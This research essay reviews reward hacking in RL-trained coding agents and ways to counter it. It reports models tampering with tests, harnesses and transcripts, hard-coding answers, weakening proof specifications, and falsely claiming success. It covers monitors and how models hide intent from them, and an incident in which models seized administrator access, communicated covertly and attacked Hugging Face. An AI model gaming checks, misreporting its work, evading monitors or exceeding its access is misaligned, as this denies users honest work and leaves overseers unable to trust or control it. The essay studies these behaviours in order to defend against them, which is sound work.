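*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) documents test hacking in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces passages that the models wrote during training. In one, the model considers writing a worthless function and bypassing the check so that it always reports success.

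In Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack, either in synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on some of the coding environments Anthropic uses for its own models, and it learned to hack them. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its trainers' aims, and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, including on the code for the study itself.

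According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, so that it wasn't learning to disobey, worked better. This is meant to keep hacking from leading to other misbehaviour, but training still rewards the hacking.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, compared a leaky grader with a strict one. They trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems. The leaky grader ran each submission inside a standard testing program, which also loaded any extra files the model supplied, so a submission could interfere with its own test report. The strict grader started the solution in a separate process, called the function directly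 and compared its output with the expected answer. The reward depended only on the leaky grader and a formatting term, and the team used the strict grader as an audit.

A submission counted as a hack only if it contained a known way of interfering with the tests, passed the leaky grader and failed the strict one. Requiring all three avoids counting submissions whose suspicious code never ran or that failed the strict grader for an unrelated reason.

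As in Anthropic's study, the models first learned about the grader's weaknesses, either from the system prompt or from documents earlier in training. When the prompt described the weaknesses, the pass rate under the leaky grader rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Instructions not to hack delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. When the models learned from documents instead, the leaky pass rate also rose above the strict one for all four models, and the known hacks accounted for most of the gap.

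The two Qwen models sometimes passed the strict grader, but mainly by hard-coding answers to the test cases. The strict grader used the same test inputs as the leaky one, so it couldn't distinguish hard-coded answers from a real solution. A strict grader blocks the exploits its designers anticipated, but a model can still pass it by cheating in other ways.

Neither study shows how soon a model would discover such weaknesses unaided. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites a preregistered GRPO experiment on basic Python problems in which leaky tests changed results on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. Training can't reward a policy for exploiting a weakness it never tries. Larger models are more likely to try one because documentation of testing tools is common in their training text.

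### Which shortcuts still pay in a hardened environment

The Qwen Team had already closed some obvious leaks in its training environments. It stripped each repository's history of any changes made after the original fix, and it turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then checked rollouts by Qwen-Turbo, one of the team's models, for suspicious behaviour. Overall, 59.99% of rollouts passed.

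| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Difference from overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Looking up the fix outside the repository | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
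| Fetching an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |

These figures fit the condition above. Changing the tests or the evaluation software was associated with a lower pass rate, presumably because the grader no longer relied on what the agent had changed. Fetching an existing solution was associated with a higher pass rate. A correct solution passes even a perfectly protected grader when the agent has copied it, so hiding the tests does not prevent this shortcut.

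However, this comparison pools all tasks, while GRPO compares rollouts of the same task. If agents tamper mostly on hard tasks, their low pass rate may reflect the difficulty of those tasks, and GRPO may not penalise tampering. Likewise, if agents fetch solutions mostly when they are stuck, the advantage of fetching on a given task is larger than 12 points.

Even so, about 3.4% of all rollouts tampered with the harness and still passed, slightly more than the 3.1% that fetched a solution and passed. Some of the tampering rollouts probably passed because their code was correct, but the update reinforces the tampering along with the code.

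### A monitor that corrects the reward

The Qwen Team added a monitor to training to remove the reward for shortcuts. It reads a log of each rollout, including the commands, network requests, files opened and final patch, and checks the log against a list of suspicious patterns. A match triggers a penalty on the policy's tokens, which reduces the reward for the shortcut. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of rollouts, mainly those that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any recurring new shortcuts to the list.

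The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor and tested both models on three versions of SWE-bench. It divided the successes into "hacked" ones, which triggered the monitor, and "clean" ones, which didn't. Adding the two gives the ordinary pass rate.

| Benchmark | Without monitor: clean + hacked = total | With monitor: clean + hacked = total |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% + 41.35% = 77.84% | 64.98% + 0.70% = 65.68% |
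| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% + 23.76% = 74.49% | 66.33% + 0.84% = 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% + 20.61% = 54.04% | 50.27% + 0.13% = 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% + 28.57% = 68.79% | 60.53% + 0.56% = 61.09% |

The unmonitored model's ordinary pass rate was 7.7 points higher, but about 42% of its successes involved a shortcut. Late in the unmonitored run, clean successes fell sharply, but the pass rate could stay high because hacked successes made up for the loss. The reward was based on the same pass-or-fail result, so it did not reflect the decline in clean successes.

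It is less certain how much better the monitored model is at coding, partly because the Qwen Team used the monitor both to shape the reward and to measure the result. If the policy learned a shortcut that the monitor misses, the team would have counted those successes as clean. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) summarises a result from Baker and colleagues. On two widespread hacks, a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60% of cases, while one that read its reasoning caught 95%. The Qwen Team's monitor, like the first of these, relies on the record of actions.

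Baker and colleagues found that when they trained too hard against a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, the model learned to hide its intent and kept hacking. Penalising a list of actions avoids the incentive to hide intent but encourages the model to find actions that aren't on the list, which is why the Qwen Team keeps updating it.

The other uncertainty is that the clean rate counts every hacked success as a failure, although the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an auditing agent reviewed Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro and found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful ones. When Cursor sealed the repository history and restricted web access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks, but its score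 fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved around three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

If the same were true of the unmonitored Qwen-Turbo, its pass rate without shortcuts would be about 61%, the same as the monitored model's. This is only an illustration, since Opus 4.8 is a different and probably stronger model. But it means the 20-point rise in clean successes could be mostly a change in how the model gets its answers. Running both versions of Qwen-Turbo in a sealed environment would settle this and give a measurement that doesn't depend on the monitor.

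### Scoring tampering below an honest failure

A trainer can also score tampering below an honest failure. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* with agents that write programs and proofs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks whether code meets a formal specification for every possible input. An agent can cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume something the agent was supposed to prove.

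Ma and colleagues therefore audit each submission for both. The verifier splits a proof into separate obligations, such as showing that a loop always ends, and the score uses the weighted share of them that the agent has met:

score = share of obligations met − 1 if the specification was changed − 3 if something was assumed instead of proved + 2 if the program verifies and passes the audit

A complete, honest proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the agent changed the specification scores between −1 and 0. Submitting nothing scores −1.5, and assuming the result instead of proving it scores −2 or less.

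This ranking lets the policy learn even when every attempt fails. Suppose three of four rollouts submit honest partial proofs that score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the fourth verifies against a weakened specification and scores 0. The fourth is below the group's average of 0.375, so the update makes its actions less likely. A strict pass-or-fail grader would give all four rollouts 0, and the policy would learn nothing from them. A grader that accepted the verifier's result would reward only the fourth.

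At the start of training, the audit rejected between 10% and 45% of submissions, depending on model size, even though the agents had instructions not to change the specification. The share fell in every run on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, and came close to zero for the largest model. The penalty applied from the start, so there is no earlier period without it for comparison. Some early changes to the specification may also have been copying mistakes, which would become rarer as the models improved.

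The audit is better at catching changes to the specification than unproved assumptions. Ma and colleagues know what the specification should be, so they can compare it with the submitted one and catch any change to its meaning. To find unproved assumptions, they search for a list of forbidden constructs, which works only if the list is complete. In one episode, the agent worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy and inserted an assumption. The verifier accepted the whole program, but the audit penalised it. On the next turn, the agent considered whether a differently phrased assumption would pass the audit.

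Restoring the original tests before grading undoes any changes the agent made to them, because a known original exists. The Qwen Team's monitor, like the search for assumptions, relies on a list, so it can miss tampering that the list doesn't cover.

### Cheating when no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating with programming tasks whose visible tests contradict the instructions. An agent that follows the instructions fails, so every pass involves cheating, and nobody has to judge whether a pass was honest, as is usually necessary. The tasks resemble faulty ones that get into training, where an agent can earn a reward only by tampering.

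Ghosh ran three Claude models on tasks from this benchmark. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the specification and one that contradicted it. Seven models attempted each task six times.

| Model | Ghosh: share of attempts that cheated | Ozer and Nti: share of attempts that cheated |
|---|---|---|
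| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 86% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | not tested | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 65% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | not tested | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 69% |

Sonnet 5.5's two rates show how much the result depends on the task and the prompt. Ozer and Nti told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, while Ghosh's set-up allowed the agent to change the tests. Neither study included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

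In 440 of the 467 cheating attempts that Ozer and Nti observed, the agent rewrote its solution to satisfy the contradictory test. It edited the test file in only 27, so protecting that file would have prevented few of these cheats. Hidden tests that matched the specification would have caught the rest, because a solution written to pass the wrong test fails them.

Ozer and Nti's instructions conflicted because the agent had to follow the specification, but the task counted as accepted only when all tests passed. When they added a note saying that the specification took priority and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Unclear priorities therefore explain much of the cheating in this study, although the agents had recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the cheating attempts.

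A clear prompt may work less well during training, when cheating earns a reward. In Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues' experiments, models still learned to hack when the prompt prohibited it, but later and less often. Cheating rates in finished models can't show how much of the cheating came from training.

### Do hardened environments solve the problem?

One could object that this is an engineering problem. If the tests are hidden, the network is off and the repository contains no trace of the fix, tampering can't earn anything, so training won't reinforce it. Some evidence supports this. When Rajan had an agent attack 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, it didn't get past any of the graders. The Qwen Team's figures also suggest that hardening removed much of the benefit of tampering with tests.

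But a stronger model may be able to exploit an environment that a weaker one can't. Rajan asked models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. The models saw the tests and part of the correct fix, which a policy in training normally doesn't see. Without that part of the fix, Sonnet 5.5 still succeeded on 32.0%.

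Repairing a benchmark helps but takes a lot of work. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version, and single-attempt attacks succeeded on 23 of them.

Ordinary training data contain similar errors, even when no one has asked the model to cheat. Rajan examined 873 coding attempts from a dataset used to train an open coding agent. The dataset included only attempts that passed their tests, so passing the tests acted as the reward. A model reviewing the patches judged 6.9% of them to be wrong, and estimates from different reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. Some of the wrong patches were shortcuts, such as one that handled the exact input in the test as a special case, and others may have been honest mistakes, but all of them were rewarded because they passed.

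Once a wrong fix is known, a better test can often catch it. Rajan's repair process produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in this data. But when language models wrote such tests for SWE-bench tasks, 61.9% of the tests rejected the correct fix. Adding these tests without checking them would stop honest work from passing, and shortcuts would again be the only way to earn a reward.

Hardening also doesn't remove a habit the agent already has. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui believes the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers, but didn't test that explanation. The explanation is consistent with how GRPO works, because a sealed environment doesn't penalise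 searching for the answer on tasks where every rollout fails.

Such habits can cause harm when the environment has an exploitable flaw. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this after a system crash in early July, revoked the access, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

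## Why do trained agents report success they have not confirmed?

An agent can falsely report that it has finished its work without tampering with the tests. A grader that runs hidden tests on the final files doesn't read the agent's closing message, so it doesn't directly reward or punish a false one. Training can still make false messages more common, because GRPO spreads credit over the whole rollout, including the closing message, and because some other graders do read that message.

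### Stopping early and saying so

An agent can stop without checking its work, stop after a check has failed, or claim that a check ran or passed when it didn't. Only the false claim necessarily misleads the user, because an agent that stops early can still report accurately that "I haven't run the tests" or "two tests still fail."

Agents that falsely claim success have often done real work. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compares each builder's final report with the record of its actions. In six reports on agent-creation tasks, builders made claims that the record contradicted. In four of these, they claimed that code worked or had passed verification, although they had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program for repairing repositories produced the required output on both development cases, but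 the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 339 claims from real conversations in which a developer challenged the agent and the agent then admitted the problem. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Only 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check, and 3.8% misstated what the agent had done or when.

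In one misreported check, the agent filtered the output of a code-checking tool so that it saw only the number of files checked. It then announced "All clean", but a later run found a formatting error. Another 16.5% of claims treated a genuine edit or a narrow test as proof of something broader. One agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and told the user it should start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. However, the sample contains only claims that users noticed, and an invented test run is harder to notice than a broken feature.

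### What an honest "I could not finish" earns

Suppose an agent is nearly out of turns and has a patch with a 5% chance of passing. Submitting it has an expected reward of 0.05. Discarding it and reporting failure earns 0, the same as submitting a wrong patch and calling it finished. Submitting therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the patch has any chance of passing.

When a failed patch scores the same as giving up, GRPO can push the policy toward submitting unconfirmed patches but never toward giving up. Suppose that four of eight rollouts submit a patch with a 5% chance of passing and the other four give up. In about 81% of such groups every rollout fails, and the policy learns nothing. In most of the rest, one patch passes, which gives the four rollouts that submitted a combined advantage of about +1.5 and the four that gave up about −1.5.

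*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, argues that binary grading encourages question-answering models to guess. A binary grader gives 1 to an acceptable answer and 0 to everything else, including "I don't know". A model that is unsure can still earn 1 by guessing, so abstaining is never its best choice. Kalai and colleagues reviewed the evaluations behind popular leaderboards and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks that give none.

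The argument explains why an agent submits doubtful work, but not why it calls that work finished. When a model answers a question with a guess, it also presents the guess as correct. A coding agent's message is separate from its files, so the 5% patch earns the same reward whether the agent writes "done" or "I doubt this works". An agent can often run a test instead of guessing, unlike a model answering from memory.

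An agent's report receives credit along with everything else in the rollout. In *AgentSWE*, the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, while all nine unsupported reports claimed completion. Such accurate admissions mostly occur in failing rollouts. Suppose that, of eight rollouts, four pass and report success, two fail but report success, and two fail and admit it. If each pass earns +1 and each failure −1, the claims of success receive a total credit of 4 − 2 = +2 and the admissions receive −2, although the grader read neither.

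The actual effect is probably smaller. An agent that has seen a test fail and can't fix the code will fail the task whatever it reports, so admitting the failure and falsely claiming success receive the same penalty. On average, the training update doesn't favor either one. Admissions become rarer only if the agent learns a general preference for confident endings and applies it to these cases.

Graders that read the agent's closing message could have a stronger effect. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues suggest in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) that human or model raters may score a report that discloses a gap below one that claims completeness. They point out that OpenAI attributed the false claims of o3, its 2025 reasoning model, to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

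Yang and colleagues cite a similar case from Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates what an agent's tools would return. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, and a judge then scored them higher even though they were no more accurate. But judges don't always reward confident wording. In another experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

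False claims could also arise even if training never rewarded them. If an agent nearly always finishes its training tasks, an accurate report of what it did is also a report of completion, so the reward can't train it to distinguish the two. The difference would appear only on longer tasks, where finishing takes more effort. Smyth and colleagues didn't test which explanation is right.

### How often agents overclaim

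The newest models still stop too soon. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and on research tasks they relied on their first attempts. This is evidence that the models check and revise their work too little, but not that they make false reports.

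Developers' figures for recent models mostly cover broader behaviour than false reports of success. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol over 54,000 internal coding tasks. The flags cover several kinds of misbehaviour, so false reports of success may have fallen by more or less than half. That month Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed system prompts instructing it to assert things it knew to be false, which is different from falsely reporting success without being told to.

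Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a more direct test, in which models had to summarise a coding session where tests had failed and features were missing. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5. By this measure, Anthropic had nearly solved the problem in the latter two models.

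Smyth and colleagues, who got quite different results, gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review. A program then searched the recorded tool output and counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file appeared. It also counted files read by subagents, the helper agents to which some models delegate work. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A language model then judged whether the final report disclosed the gap. The table shows results for the eight proprietary models.

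| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these, admitted the gap | Of these, didn't mention it | Of these, claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 9.8% | 56.1% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
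| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |

Fable 5's 4.6% and 73.6% can both be right because the tests differ. In Anthropic's test, the failures were in the session that the model had to summarise. In a file review, nothing fails when the agent skips a file, so the agent has to keep track of what it hasn't done to report honestly. Models seem to have become much better at reporting visible failures than at reporting omissions.

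Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The 73.6% shouldn't be taken as a rate for ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed large, scattered sets of files after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

Yang and colleagues provide a better estimate for everyday use. They sampled 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2%. That figure includes wrong numbers and mistaken technical explanations, so the share of reports with a false claim of success must be lower. When users challenged a claim, resolving it took another 4.3 user turns on average. Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5, summarised in the *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), found the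 same habits. The model skipped checks that required almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

Developers' own tests may also understate the problem if models behave better when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and 32% of those of Opus 5, an investigation of the model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made. Anthropic said little about how this awareness changed the models' behaviour, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

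### Credit for admitting failure

A trainer could give partial credit to an agent that admits it couldn't finish. If an admission earns 0.2 and ends the attempt, the agent does better by giving up whenever its chance of passing is below 20%. This removes the reason to submit a patch with a 5% chance of passing, but it also teaches the agent to abandon tasks that it could pass one time in six. Penalising wrong submissions has a similar effect. If a wrong patch loses c points and giving up earns 0, submitting is worthwhile only when the chance of passing exceeds c ÷ (1 + c), which is 20% for a penalty of 0.25.

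OpenAI limited this side effect when it corrected o3, by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks, where the agent had no success to give up. Smyth and colleagues note that the GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This figure can't show whether the remedy failed, because there is no version of GPT-5.6 trained without it for comparison. The tasks also differ. The agents in Smyth and colleagues' study could have read every file, and an agent that has learned to admit that a task is impossible may not have learned to admit that it skipped part of a possible one.

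Scoring the files and the report separately avoids the incentive to give up. Suppose the agent earns 1 if its work passes, plus 0.2 if its report correctly states whether the work passes. If it submits its best attempt, a patch that has a 5% chance of passing, its expected reward is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 if it claims success and 0.05 + 0.19 = 0.24 if it says the patch probably doesn't work. Failing on purpose is never better, since it earns at most 0.2. However, this scheme rewards the agent for predicting the grader's verdict rather than describing its checks, so an agent could write "this probably doesn't work" on every hard task without running anything.

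### Penalties for claims that the record contradicts

A trainer could instead compare the report with the rollout and penalise any claim that the record contradicts. A program can do this for simple claims, such as a claim that the agent opened every file. For free-form reports, Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and their list of common discrepancies to compare each claim with the record. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims in 409 reports, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

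Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector only as a detector, and using it to set rewards would raise new problems. It wrongly flagged about 2.2% of faithful claims. Reports averaged about six claims each, so if the errors were independent, a report containing only faithful claims would trigger a false alarm roughly 13% of the time. An agent trained on these rewards could reduce that risk by making fewer claims.

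Grok-4.6's results in the table above show why that matters. It rarely claimed to have completed a review when it hadn't, but it didn't mention the gap in two-thirds of its incomplete reviews. Penalizing only false statements could lead other models to omit the gaps in their work instead of lying about them, so the penalty would have to cover undisclosed gaps too.

The agent must also be unable to alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Logs that the harness writes outside the agent's environment would be harder to fake.

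### Confessions and the objection that they can be gamed

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) presented a method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, the confession, which a grader rewards only for honesty. The model keeps its reward for the main task whatever it admits. OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. For example, an agent that earned a reward of 1 by editing a test still has 1 if it denies this in the confession, and gets 1 plus the honesty reward if it admits it.

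OpenAI calls the method an early proof of concept. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure combines two rates, so it could be low because the model usually confessed or because it seldom misbehaved. The method also does not remove the reward for the shortcut. If the trainer used confessions to take that reward away, the model would lose its incentive to confess. The closing message could still mislead the user, unless the developer separately trains the model to make that message honest or shows the user the confession.

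A grader also scores the confession, and a policy can learn to satisfy that grader without being honest. It might admit to trivial faults and leave out a serious one, or report no problems whenever the grader is unlikely to find any. OpenAI argues that models are less likely to hack the confession reward than the task reward, because a model loses nothing by telling the truth, while a lie has to get past the grader to succeed.

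This reply is convincing for claims that a grader can easily verify. The log records whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit, so a lie about it is easy to catch. A claim that the fix handles every case is as hard to verify as the fix itself, and a grader that can't tell may reward a false "no problems" as readily as a true one. An agent also can't report an error it hasn't noticed. In Luo and colleagues' study, about half of the first candidates that passed the agent's own checks were wrong, so an agent could honestly report that its checks passed and still misinform the user.

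## How can training reward coding agents for tests that catch errors?

A trainer can run the agent's tests on patches already known to be right or wrong, and reward the agent for tests that pass on the right patches and fail on the wrong ones. Rewarding tests simply for passing would not work, because an agent that writes both the patch and the test can make the same mistake in both.

*ExecCritic* gives the example of a function that fails only on an empty list. The agent overlooks this case, writes a fix for ordinary lists, and tests only ordinary lists, so the test passes and the bug remains. If training rewarded the agent for passing its own tests, this rollout would earn as much as one that fixed the bug, and the agent could earn the reward most easily by writing undemanding tests.

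Asking the agent to recheck its work doesn't help much, because the same misreading can affect the second check. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, a team from Stanford and AWS AI Labs had a model audit its finished patches up to three times. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. With the audits, the model solved 36.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.8% for a single attempt per issue.

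### Scoring a test by the wrong patches it rejects

The team's training method supplies the missing evidence by deliberately producing wrong patches. For each issue, the agent writes a patch and a test made up of assertions, which compare an actual result with an expected one. The trainer then generates eight variants of the patch. Fixed rules produce some of them, for instance by changing a boundary or a logical condition, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes others that look plausible but behave differently.

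The trainer uses the issue's hidden tests to determine which variants are wrong, and drops any variant that passes them. The agent's test should reject the remaining variants and the wrong patches from other rollouts in the group, and its score is based on the share it rejects. A rejection counts only if an assertion fails, so a test that crashes on every variant earns nothing. The trainer also checks that the test runs the lines the patch changed.

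In one example, which combines details from two real rollouts, a rule wrongly rejected a legal separator character. The agent's test caught all eight faulty variants because it checked for exact outputs on inputs chosen to expose different kinds of fault. A test that only checked that the reported input no longer caused an error would have caught at most one.

If some variants survive, the agent sees them and can revise its patch or test for up to three rounds. It never sees the hidden tests or their results.

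### Why a good test can't outweigh a wrong patch

A trainer that pays for tests risks getting an agent that writes excellent tests for broken code. The weights in the reward prevent this:

reward = 3.0 × correct patch + 1.0 × test score + 0.4 × edit placement + 0.2 × reproducing the bug first

The first term is 1 if the patch passes the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The last two lie between 0 and 1, and count only if the patch is correct or the test score is positive. The test score is

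test score = share of wrong patches rejected + 0.5 if the test rejects all of them − penalty

The penalty is 0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch from the agent, and 0.25 if it rejects a correct one. The test score therefore lies between −0.5 and 1.5. A correct patch earns at least 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, and a wrong one earns at most 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.1, so every correct rollout scores higher than every incorrect one.

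The test score also lets the policy learn from groups in which every patch is wrong, because those rollouts can still earn different rewards. But the advantage applies to the patch as well as the test. If one rollout in a group of six wrong patches has a perfect test and earns 1.5 while the others earn 0, its advantage is about +2.2, and the update makes its wrong patch more likely too.

When the team lowered the reward's weight on correctness, the agent's tests became slightly more precise, but the share of issues it solved fell from 43.0% to 38.9%.

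The team also gave individual assertions a bonus, because GRPO otherwise gives everything in a rollout the same credit. Each rejected variant is worth one unit, weighted by its type of fault and split equally among the assertions that caught it. An assertion therefore gets less credit for catching a variant that others also catch. Suppose one assertion catches variants A and B, another catches only A, and a third catches nothing. With equal weights, the first gets 1.5 units, the second 0.5 and the third 0, or 75%, 25% and 0% of the bonus.

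The bonus applies only to rollouts that score above the group's average, and only if the patch is right or the test rejected every wrong patch. *Ockhamareto* (2026) uses a similar scheme to train models to write tests, with an added reward for keeping the set of tests small. This required a custom tool, because standard tools report only how many variants a whole set of tests catches.

### What each part of the reward added

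The team trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct to imitate 5,061 attempts at 230 SWE-bench Verified issues. They then ran several versions of reinforcement learning from that model, each with the same issues, number of updates and number of rollouts. They evaluated the resulting models on the other 270 issues.

| Reward | Issues solved | Precision of the tests | Correct alternative patches accepted |
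|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% | 60.0% |
| Correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| Correct patches and test score | 40.7% | 38.4% | 72.0% |
| Full method, with credit for assertions | 43.0% | 41.7% | 78.0% |
| Same, with credit spread evenly over assertions | 41.5% | 38.0% | 73.0% |
| Same, with credit shuffled among assertions | 40.0% | 31.5% | 64.0% |

The full method more than doubles the gain that outcome reward alone provides in precision, the share of accepted patches that are correct, but the gain in solved issues is modest. Of 270 issues, the agent solved 107 when training rewarded only correct patches, 110 when the reward included the test score, and 116 with the full method. The nine extra issues could partly be luck. The tests improved much more, and precision fell when the team shuffled the credit, which suggests that it matters which assertions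 receive credit.

In another comparison relevant to shared mistakes, the team removed the variants and rewarded only consistency between the agent's patch and its own test. The agent solved 38.1% of issues with a precision of 29.5%, no better than when it was rewarded only for correct patches.

To compare the tests on equal terms, the team also ran them on a fixed collection of right and wrong patches from several models. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent only for correct patches raised the share of wrong patches rejected from 73.0% to 78.0%, and the full method raised it to 87.4%. The tests did not simply become stricter, because the share of right patches accepted also rose, from 72% to 74% with outcome reward and to 80% with the full method. Outcome reward therefore improved error detection in this run, by about a third as much as the full method. The comparison doesn't measure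 whether the agent can repair the errors its tests find.

Precision remains low despite these rates because most of the patches are wrong. The figures imply that only about one in nine is right, so a test that accepts 80% of right patches and 12.6% of wrong ones still accepts more wrong patches than right ones.

After reinforcement learning, the median test also went from no assertions to 11 and became nine lines shorter. The earlier tests resembled the test files full of print statements that Chen, Peng and colleagues found. The better tests helped on their own, raising the share of issues solved from 31.9% to 36.5% when the team combined them with the original model's patches.

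### Errors of an unfamiliar kind

An agent could learn to catch the variants used in training without getting better at catching real mistakes. The trained agent's tests rejected 91% of wrong patches made by the rules it trained on and 84% of those made by rules the team held back. They rejected 79% of variants written by a model that played no part in training and 74% of ordinary wrong patches from other coding models.

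The fall from 91% to 74% is probably due to the real mistakes being harder to catch, rather than to overfitting. The agent showed nearly the same fall, from 80% to 62%, before reinforcement learning, when it had not yet trained on the variants. Training added 11 or 12 points for every source, which suggests that much of the skill carried over.

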